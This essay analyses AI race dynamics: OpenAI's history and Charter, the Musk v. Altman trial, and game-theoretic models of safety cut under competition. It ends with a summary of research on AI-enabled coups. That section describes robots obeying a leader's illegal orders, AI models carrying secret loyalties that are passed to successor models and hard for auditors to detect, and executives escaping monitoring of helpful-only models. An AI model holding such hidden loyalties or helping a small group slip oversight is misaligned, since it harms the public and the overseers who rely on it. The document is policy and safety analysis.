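Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* emphasizes that they did not fully trust Altman either. They could not understand why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control.

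The email should be read with some caution, because the two men were in a fight over shares and titles and had an obvious reason to appeal to principle. But they had raised the point before. In late August, after talking to them, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis noted that their one non-negotiable demand was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of an AGI. They also offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if it would keep Musk involved.

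Musk replied to the email nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. They agreed to keep the nonprofit and shelved the for-profit plan. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that the only ways forward he could see were a big expansion of OpenAI, Tesla's AI group, or both. He left the board the next month.

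Brockman and Sutskever had argued that good intentions are no substitute for a structure that can restrain the person at the top. OpenAI's structure gave the board the legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, and the board did so in November 2023. He returned within days, and two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

### The promise to stop competing

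In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter in which it said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The two sides would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

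The promise would let the leading lab take as long as it needs to make its AI safe without losing first place, because its closest rival would drop out and lend its staff. That would also leave a single project with no close competitor, which is the situation OpenAI's founders had wanted to prevent. They tried to limit that danger by promising to help only a project that shared their values, but the Charter doesn't define "value-aligned" and leaves the judgment to OpenAI. In 2018 the lab most likely to be ahead was DeepMind, whose leader Brockman and Sutskever had described as a possible dictator, so it is hard to imagine them handing their work to him. The clause also has no effect unless OpenAI is behind and willing to say so.

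For a while, OpenAI limited how much its investors could earn. In March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. In the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing.

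The promise is still formally in place, though OpenAI says little about it. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. OpenAI had to satisfy the state of California when it restructured as an ordinary for-profit company with a public mission, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. It is less clear whether anyone could enforce a particular clause. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control, but this requirement does not cover edits to the Charter.

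OpenAI's newer documents omit the Charter's promise to step aside. Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* without it, and Euronews (2026) pointed out the omission at the time. He wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is weaker than the Charter's promise because a lab can collaborate for a while and stay in the race, but it is better in that it gives public bodies a role they did not have in the Charter's clause. In June, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five principles guide its work.

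Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring, asked OpenAI in September to confirm that it still stands by the Charter's promise and to describe how it has prepared to keep it. In an earlier update, the coalition had counted the promise among the commitments that survived the restructuring. If OpenAI shared Amodei's view that powerful AI might be only a year or two away, and thought that Anthropic would probably build it, the Charter's condition for acting on the promise would be nearly met. OpenAI has not announced that it will stop competing with any other developer.

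OpenAI came closest to such a merger in 2023. After firing Altman, OpenAI's board approached Anthropic's Amodei about combining the two companies and about becoming OpenAI's chief executive, according to Palazzolo, in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. Amodei quickly turned down the job. The board seems to have been looking mainly for a new leader, so the episode is little evidence of how the Charter's promise would work if a rival were about to build AGI.

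OpenAI has dropped other early commitments. Under an earlier version of its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. That clause appeared to end on April 27, 2026 (Willison, 2026), the day after Altman published his principles. In 2024, OpenAI had cut its official mission statement to a single sentence that does not mention safety (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). Like the contract between Google and DeepMind, the Microsoft clause and the promise to assist were to take effect when AGI arrived or was near. Such promises are easy to make when AGI seems decades away, and a company has more reason to drop them as AGI gets closer.

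### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and of enriching themselves from a charity he had given $38 million. He wanted up to $134 billion returned to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from the board. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had not been given sole control. It also pointed out that he now owned a competitor, xAI.

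The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On May 18 a jury of nine deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, so no court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the original mission. Musk's lawyer told the Daily Journal that he believed he would have won if the jury had reached that question.

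Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026)). His chances look poor. DW reported the judge's view that an appeal might be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026. In June, another judge dismissed a separate case in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets (South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)), and xAI appealed in July (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

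The trial added less about OpenAI's early years than the publicity suggested, because the most revealing emails had been public well before it began. One exhibit did supply a name that an earlier release had redacted. In December 2018 Musk had put OpenAI's chance of mattering at zero without a dramatic change, and written that humanity's future was "in the hands of" someone whom the Tech Emails Files, a collection of trial exhibits, names as Demis. Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, which matters because he had admitted in 2017 that the hope of a much smaller fortune had affected his judgment about control.

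OpenAI's lawyers defended its restructuring by arguing that the company had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind. This may be a good defense, but it is also a clear description of how fear of a rival can wear away the safeguards a lab starts with. OpenAI wanted to keep AGI out of Google's sole control, which meant matching Google's spending. To attract the investors it needed, OpenAI first offered them capped profits and then, in 2025, removed the cap.

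Zico Kolter testified that the nonprofit's safety committee, which he chairs, had formally asked for a delay twice and that nobody had pushed back. The committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. At least one internal check at OpenAI has therefore slowed a release. But the public learned of the delays only through a billionaire's lawsuit against the company, and Kolter did not say which models he meant or what was wrong with them.

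### New labs from people who left the old ones

In a popular account, fear of each lab led to the founding of the next. In this account, Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they feared Google. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk started xAI in 2023. Sutskever, who had helped to fire Altman, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Altman and Amodei now run the labs that compete most directly with each other. When Altman published a call for regulation in 2015, he thanked Amodei more warmly than any other reader for commenting on it.

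OpenAI is a clear example of a lab founded out of fear that a rival would dominate the world. Altman named Google in his first email to Musk. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won "with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". The other cases are less clear. The founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence had reason to distrust OpenAI's leaders, but distrusting an employer is not the same as fearing it will dominate the world. With xAI, fear is hard to separate from rivalry. Musk says he wants AI to be safe, but he had lost a fight over control of OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyers called his lawsuit a tactic to slow a competitor. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, the timing of his filings did little to dispel that impression.

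Some of these labs would have been founded anyway because investors were willing to fund top researchers. In early 2016 Facebook verbally offered one of OpenAI's researchers about $1.25 million a year, and people that valuable can usually find someone to fund a company of their own. DeepMind started in 2010 without a feared rival, and Meta, Moonshot and Google's own research groups do not fit the pattern of labs founded to counter one at all. Listing only the four labs that do fit makes the pattern look stronger than it is across the industry.

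The founders of all four labs had been close to an earlier lab and had lost influence over it. Musk had lost his stake in DeepMind. Amodei and Sutskever had been senior at OpenAI, and Musk had sat on its board. Each believed that the people in charge could not be trusted with AGI, or at least that he would handle it better. None of them could turn to a public authority with the power to investigate the lab and stop it if they were right. They could stay and argue, go to the press or start a competitor, and for someone who could raise a billion dollars the last option was the most attractive. If this is right, weak public oversight has helped increase the number of labs, and a regulator with those powers might have kept some of these disputes from leading to new companies.

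### Whether several labs are safer than one

The founders argued for another lab mainly because they thought power was safer when divided. Brockman wrote for Wired that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. He also hoped that OpenAI's example would keep other developers "honest and open", and that it could give governments advice they would trust more than a company's. In the Charter, OpenAI added that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". These arguments all rest on Altman's premise that someone would build AGI regardless, in which case the choice was between Google alone and Google with competition.

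Alexander doubted that a monopoly was dangerous enough to justify the risk. He thought the government would probably break up or regulate a company that was becoming too powerful, as it had threatened to do with Microsoft, long before the company became its equal. A company could overpower the state only if its AI improved too fast for the government to notice, and in that case giving the technology to more people would be reckless. He preferred constitutional government to rule by Google, but he thought human extinction would be far worse than either.

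His confidence in the government is the weakest part of his argument, because a lab can keep its best model to itself, whereas officials could see Microsoft's products in everyday use. His view about speed had better support. People in the field had told him that competition was intensifying, and OpenAI's arrival added to it. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind planned to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff. The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each and asked them to promise to ignore rival offers. Two months later, Musk wanted to give the company "a high sense of urgency" and produce something significant within six to nine months. The clearest example is Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. By the following April, Google had merged its two main research groups to catch up.

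Google's researchers had invented much of the underlying technology and might eventually have moved just as fast without OpenAI. Still, there is direct evidence that new entrants speed up other labs, and little evidence that they restrain them. Brockman seemed to see the danger. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In the same email he asked for custom chips and a massive data center, and hoped to grow from 100 staff at the end of 2018 to 900 at the end of 2020.

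Events since then have supported the founders' case in one way. AI has improved gradually enough for several labs to stay close together, and Alexander agreed that dividing power could work under those conditions. But the founders imagined AI in everyone's hands, whereas a few companies now rent out access and keep their methods secret. Each company can also make it harder for the others to slow down, though how much harder depends partly on what they know about one another's progress. If a pause requires every leading lab to join, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 64 percent with two labs and 33 percent with five. Real labs watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, and a credible offer from one could bring in the others. A government that could order all of them to stop would not need their agreement.

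## A mathematical model of an AI race

Alexander's Dr. Good could do only as much testing as his lead allowed. Two years before OpenAI's launch, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already turned that idea into a formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The report models how much safety a team would give up to finish first, and how that amount changes with the number of rivals, how much they mind losing, and what they know about one another. The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016, and many later models of an AI race build on it or challenge it.

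### The rules of the race

Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses only its safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The name is slightly misleading, because a team can have low enmity without liking its rival. For example, a lab that would lose ten times as much from a disaster as from coming second has an enmity of 0.1.

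Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a margin *D*. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. If the trailing team accepts second place, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, so the trailing team can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win, it would have to make up the margin by taking fewer precautions, which means a safety level just below *s* − *D*. Its expected payoff would then be about *s* − *D*. It therefore gains by undercutting the leader unless

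*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)

This simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving its rival a reason to overtake, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, *D*/*e*)

which matches the formula in the paper.

With a lead of *D* = 0.3 and enmity of *e* = 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution. If the teams are exactly level and mind losing at all, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

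Full precautions lower a lab's score by one unit, so if they would delay the lab by a year, a margin of 0.3 is a lead of about three and a half months. How long the precautions take matters as much as the length of the lead. With *e* = 1, a lab with a four-month lead faces a 20 percent chance of disaster if full precautions take five months, but 83 percent if they take two years.

With *D* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.5, both teams would do better by agreeing to take every precaution. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the trailing team's from 0.3 to 0.5. With *e* = 1, the trailing team gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to agree. An agreement may therefore have to give the loser a share of the winnings. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, studied a bargain of this kind, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one type of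 technology. When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, although a merged project could concentrate power.

### More teams and more information

Real teams may not know every team's capability. "Racing to the Precipice" also models teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. It treats the second case as close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

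In all these cases each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than skimping on precautions. A team that knows nothing about the teams' capabilities has a 1/*n* chance of winning against *n* − 1 others. If it cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the team chooses total safety.

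The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | *μ* | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lowering enmity between teams never increases the risk, but adding teams usually does. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

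Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Once they learn their own, the weak teams start taking risks with safety. If they also learn their rivals' capability, any two leading teams that are close will cut safety to get ahead of each other. This can be less safe than when teams know only their own capability, as in the top row of the table, or safer, as in the bottom row, where enmity is lower and skill matters less.

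### Secrecy between rivals

Taken at face value, this gives labs in a fierce race a defensible reason to hide their progress from one another. A lab that announces it has nearly caught up may frighten the leader into cutting its tests short. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that teams need to reach any agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing probably promotes secrecy and so hinders public debate about the risks.

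The result also depends on the assumption that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If *k* is a team's capability minus its safety level, then

P(team 1 wins) = exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. When *m* is very large, the leader's safety level is again min(1, *D*/*e*). In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* was above about 6. At that point, a team whose score is 0.3 higher wins about six times in seven. In less decisive races public knowledge was safer, because cutting corners achieved less and teams that were far apart learned that they could relax. The top labs have been changing places within weeks, which looks like a race with plenty of luck in it, though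 the last stretch before AGI could be different.

The teams in these models also know the odds even when they don't know the facts, whereas real rivals often fear the worst. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Americans had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had 4. The example shows that secrecy can speed up a race, but it is weaker evidence about safety, since we learn little from it about which precautions the Americans skipped. OpenAI's founders similarly worried about what DeepMind was doing in secret.

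### Why a regulator is different

The harm from information in the 2013 model is not a good argument for hiding a lab's progress from a regulator. Information is harmful there because the team that receives it can respond by cutting its own precautions, and a regulator is not developing an AI. If two labs show an inspector their results in confidence, as Altman proposed in 2015, neither lab learns how close the other is.

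If the regulator can also enforce a minimum safety level, the race becomes much safer. In the earlier example with *D* = 0.3 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster was 70 percent. If the law requires both teams to keep *s* at 0.5 or above, the leader can go beyond the minimum to 0.8 and still win, because the trailing team can't catch up by cutting its safety level below 0.5. The chance of disaster then falls to 20 percent. With a minimum of 0.7, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

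This calculation assumes that the regulator can measure safety and catch anyone who cheats, and both are hard. The regulator would also have to prevent leaks, since a rival that saw the results would learn the margin. But it could tell the public whether each lab had met the minimum without revealing how far ahead anyone was.

### Which kinds of openness help

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought that openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good, but that openness about code and science, and possibly capabilities, could bring competitors closer together around the time that advanced AI arrives, which is a fall in *D* in the formula. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that took extra time or reduced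 performance.

Bostrom also saw a benefit in openness, which may make it harder for a small group to monopolize AI. He favored partial openness that would let outsiders help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. That kind of access is close to what a regulator needs and gives a competitor little to copy.

He also gave two reasons why labs published so much at the time. Able young researchers want to show what they can do, and they prefer employers who let them. Sutskever's private remark that sharing was useful "for recruitment purposes" fits this. Copying an idea also takes time, so a lab that publishes keeps a short head start. Both reasons are compatible with self-interest, and neither is likely to keep a lab publishing once a single result is worth billions of dollars.

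Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about sharing research. In his ideal case, every lab publishes every finding about capabilities at once. No lab can get ahead, so none gains by hurrying, and all of them slow to the pace they would choose together. He disagrees with Bostrom less than it appears, because sharing removes the prize only if it is complete and immediate. Sharing that only narrows the gap leaves a prize for whoever gets ahead, which is the worst case in the 2013 model. As Gan says, real releases come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. His model also leaves out Dr. Amoral, who would use the published work and ignore the danger.

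### Later models of competition

Several models from 2026 help to explain why labs race even when their leaders say they are afraid. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding firms shifts resources toward speed. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do the firm more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. On this account, an executive can sincerely want regulation and still race until it is introduced.

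Gan estimated how much a common rule on pace might reduce the risk of catastrophe. In his starting scenario, three labs racing at full speed take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. With two labs racing, the risk was 53 percent, and with four it was 81 percent. A rule that set the pace for all three labs would stretch the 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to 6 percent. If only one of the three slowed to that pace, the risk fell to 57 percent, because the other two slowed only partly. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose a strength of competition that would make the labs race at the assumed speed. When he started from 25 percent instead, the common rule lowered the risk to about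 4 percent.

The two models differ on what happens when one firm slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a convincing promise of caution leads rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of the business. When the prize is small, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

A close race is also not always the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rivals that can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. When enmity was moderate or the follower was weak, the follower held back unless it caught up, much as the 2013 model would suggest. But a capable follower that badly wanted to win was more dangerous while it was behind, because its only chance of winning was to use the technology before it understood it.

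An experiment supports the point about followers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Participants who fell behind turned to unsafe choices. The results did not support the preregistered prediction about differences between risk levels, which casts some doubt on models that assume every team weighs the danger precisely. However, people's behaviour in a game is only a rough guide to how a company's leaders would act.

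Some authors think fear of catastrophe could end a race without a treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that choose between pausing and racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause out of self-interest. With less fear, in some cases each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same, and in others the leader pauses while the follower races on. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that countries that see second place as infinitely bad will rationally dismantle their safeguards. The two papers largely disagree about the size of *e*, which can't be determined by mathematics alone.

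### Whether safety really costs speed

All these results assume that precautions slow a team down. A reader in LessWrong's *ai arms race* discussions objected that AI has to be safe in at least some respects to work in the real world, which gives teams a reason to make it safe in those respects. This is true of many precautions. For example, a chatbot that ignores its instructions is both unsafe and hard to sell.

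But teams will take the precautions that help them win in any case, so the race discourages only the others, such as a long test that delays a release and may find nothing. Stafford and colleagues similarly reply that a design that gives the greatest advantage may reduce some shared risks and still increase others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may" be at a competitive disadvantage. If most precautions help a team win, full safety adds little delay and even a short lead leaves enough time for it, so the danger is smaller, but teams may still skip the remaining precautions.

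Making a technology safer can lead people to take more risks with it. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a safety improvement sometimes raised the total risk because rivals responded by using more powerful versions that they would otherwise have avoided. Further improvements reliably lowered the total risk only once the technology was already fairly safe.

### A race with no finish line

AI labs release new models every few months, and a lab that loses one round can lead the next. The 2013 model assumes one winner and one moment of danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. The safety threshold is the level of capability that people can safely handle. It rises at a constant speed *g*, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both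 firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

Firms can still end up racing when there is no finish line. If the risk of disaster is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), they cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can, and always racing no longer makes sense. Between these cutoffs, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In that range, two firms that start level at the threshold would both prefer that they both pace, but neither can make this happen by slowing down alone.

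Information about rivals also has a different effect when firms can respond over time. In the 2013 model each team chooses only once, so it can use this information only to decide how much to skimp on safety. When firms can respond later, each knows that its rival may speed up if it does, which discourages both from speeding up first. Secrecy weakens this deterrent because a firm that breaks an agreement can build a lead before anyone reacts. If firms learn about a rival's progress after a delay *L*, that lead is *L*(1 − *g*). With a six-month delay and *g* = 0.5, it equals three months of progress at full speed. When the risk is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening it with an "embedded evaluator", an outside inspector who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's.

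Such an inspector would have to share some information about labs with their rivals, which is dangerous in the 2013 model. The two results are compatible if the labs agree on a pace first. Labs can then use this information to help enforce the agreement, whereas without one they would mainly use it to judge how hard they have to race.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the risks of describing AI development as a race alongside those of an actual race, such as an incentive to cut corners. Under the 2013 formula, this language could increase the danger by itself, because teams act on what they believe *D* and *e* to be. If speeches about world domination persuade two labs to raise their enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster at a lead of 0.3 rises from 40 to 70 percent, even though the technology is the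 same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that people may overestimate what the winner would gain.

Some of those who talk about an AI race benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the idea in an essay opposing AI safety regulation.

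Still, avoiding the word "race" would not end the competition. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh say that the rhetoric reflects real changes in strategy, as companies compete for a small pool of researchers. Altman proposed in a private email to build AI before Google did, and he and Musk needed no public campaign to persuade them. Officials and voters also can't correct for competitive pressure if nobody tells them about it. What people say about the race probably matters more than whether they mention it. OpenAI's founders gave two warnings that have opposite effects on *e*. The warning that a disaster would ruin everyone lowers it, because it makes second place look better by comparison, while the warning that the winner could become a dictator raises it.

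## A study of how a small group could use AI to seize power

In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", but they did not explain how one might come about. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar try to work out the steps in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research institute Forethought, which studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They consider AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can also run robots. They worry most about the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and senior military officers.

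### Why rulers have needed other people

Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. In 1973 the US attorney general resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, as Nixon had ordered. The premise of the Forethought report is that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers, officials and workers. A leader with enough obedient AI would hardly need fellow conspirators, and could discard any who remained after the coup.

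Coups already need surprisingly few people. In the AXRP podcast episode *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most of them side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. The Forethought report cites coups by 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981, and by 150 soldiers in Gabon who overthrew the president, though French troops restored him within days.

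Davidson applies the same logic to robots. If 10 percent of a robot army secretly obeyed a plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis, he thinks the plotter could win.

Established democracies have very rarely had military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. They are more vulnerable to an "executive coup", in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his power, as happened in Venezuela. Davidson told AXRP that AI makes executive coups a fair bit more plausible. A president with better AI could outmaneuver the opposition, and would need to win over fewer human supporters with a plausible ideology.

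### AI that openly obeys one leader

The first risk factor in the Forethought report is an AI workforce loyal to one person or a small group. This can happen without anyone planning a coup, because leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient staff, and a crisis can cut short the debate about what the AI should refuse to do.

In one of the report's examples, an army buys robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival power. The head of state insists that, as commander in chief, he must be obeyed by the robots. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which comes first if the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out his illegal orders. In another example, a lab replaces its senior engineers with an AI. The lab has the AI follow any legal instruction, because managers think stricter ethical limits would slow the work.

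Training AI to obey the law would help, but laws can be ambiguous, and in a constitutional crisis officials may disagree about what is legal. A leader with exclusive use of a very capable AI adviser could also search for a legal argument that the robots would accept but a human officer would dismiss as absurd.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its institution while working for someone else, like a human spy. It would pursue that person's interests even in situations nobody had foreseen, which would make it more flexible than a "trojan", a planted flaw that makes a model misbehave when it receives a few particular inputs.

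In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put such a loyalty into a major model without anyone noticing, because the technical work took many people. In experiments, researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. In their Forethought report, Davidson and colleagues worry about what happens once AI does the research. A chief executive could order the lab's AI to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successor, and military contractors might eventually use one of the descendants to design weapons. Even if the army tested those weapons thoroughly, it would be looking for a change made several generations earlier.

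Methods of detecting hidden loyalties in AI may improve as well. But an auditor needs access to the model's internal workings or training data, and may need AI about as capable as the lab's. If one lab is far ahead, its own staff may be the only people able to check its AI, and the AI they use to check it could have the same hidden loyalty.

### Exclusive access between projects

Loyal AI is most dangerous after governments and armies have adopted it widely. The third risk factor, which does not depend on wide adoption, is that a few people might have AI that is useful for seizing power while everyone else has much weaker AI or none. Forethought expects this concentration to grow both between projects and inside the leading one.

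Rising costs are one reason to expect fewer projects. The report estimates that the cost of developing frontier models rises by a factor of 2.5 each year, while the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of three. Over two years, staying at the frontier would become about six times as expensive, while matching today's best model would take about a ninth of the computing power. Followers could therefore keep reproducing old models cheaply but be unable to afford the newest. Governments might also merge the labs to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and rival states.

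The report includes Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. Progress would then average nine times its usual speed. A four-month lead would put a lab ahead by about the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and a one-month lead would equal nine months of ordinary progress.

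The follower would speed up too, but four months later, so the leader would have to use its lead while it was large. The report suggests that the leader might buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its rivals or sabotage their training runs. Davidson's estimate also implies a 60 percent chance that software would not produce such a jump in four months.

The estimate of the AI workforce is even less certain. An AI can work all 8,760 hours in a year, nearly five times as many as an average American worker. Davidson and colleagues calculate that a project could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers by 2030. About 20 million people work full time in research and development worldwide, so one project would have a quarter as much labor as all of them at the bottom of the range and 2,500 times as much at the top. The researchers add that greater skill could multiply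 the output by ten or more. It is hard to judge from such a wide range whether a lab could overpower a state.

### Exclusive access within the leading project

A lab can have the world's best AI without giving its chief executive much personal power, as long as many other people can use it too. In 2025, employees often had access to "helpful-only" models, which have few guardrails and rarely refuse requests. The public got more restricted versions some months later. Davidson and colleagues expect labs to limit staff access as models become more dangerous. Human researchers will also have less reason to use the most capable models once AI does the research. A chief executive could demand an exemption from the limits, perhaps by saying that monitoring slows their work.

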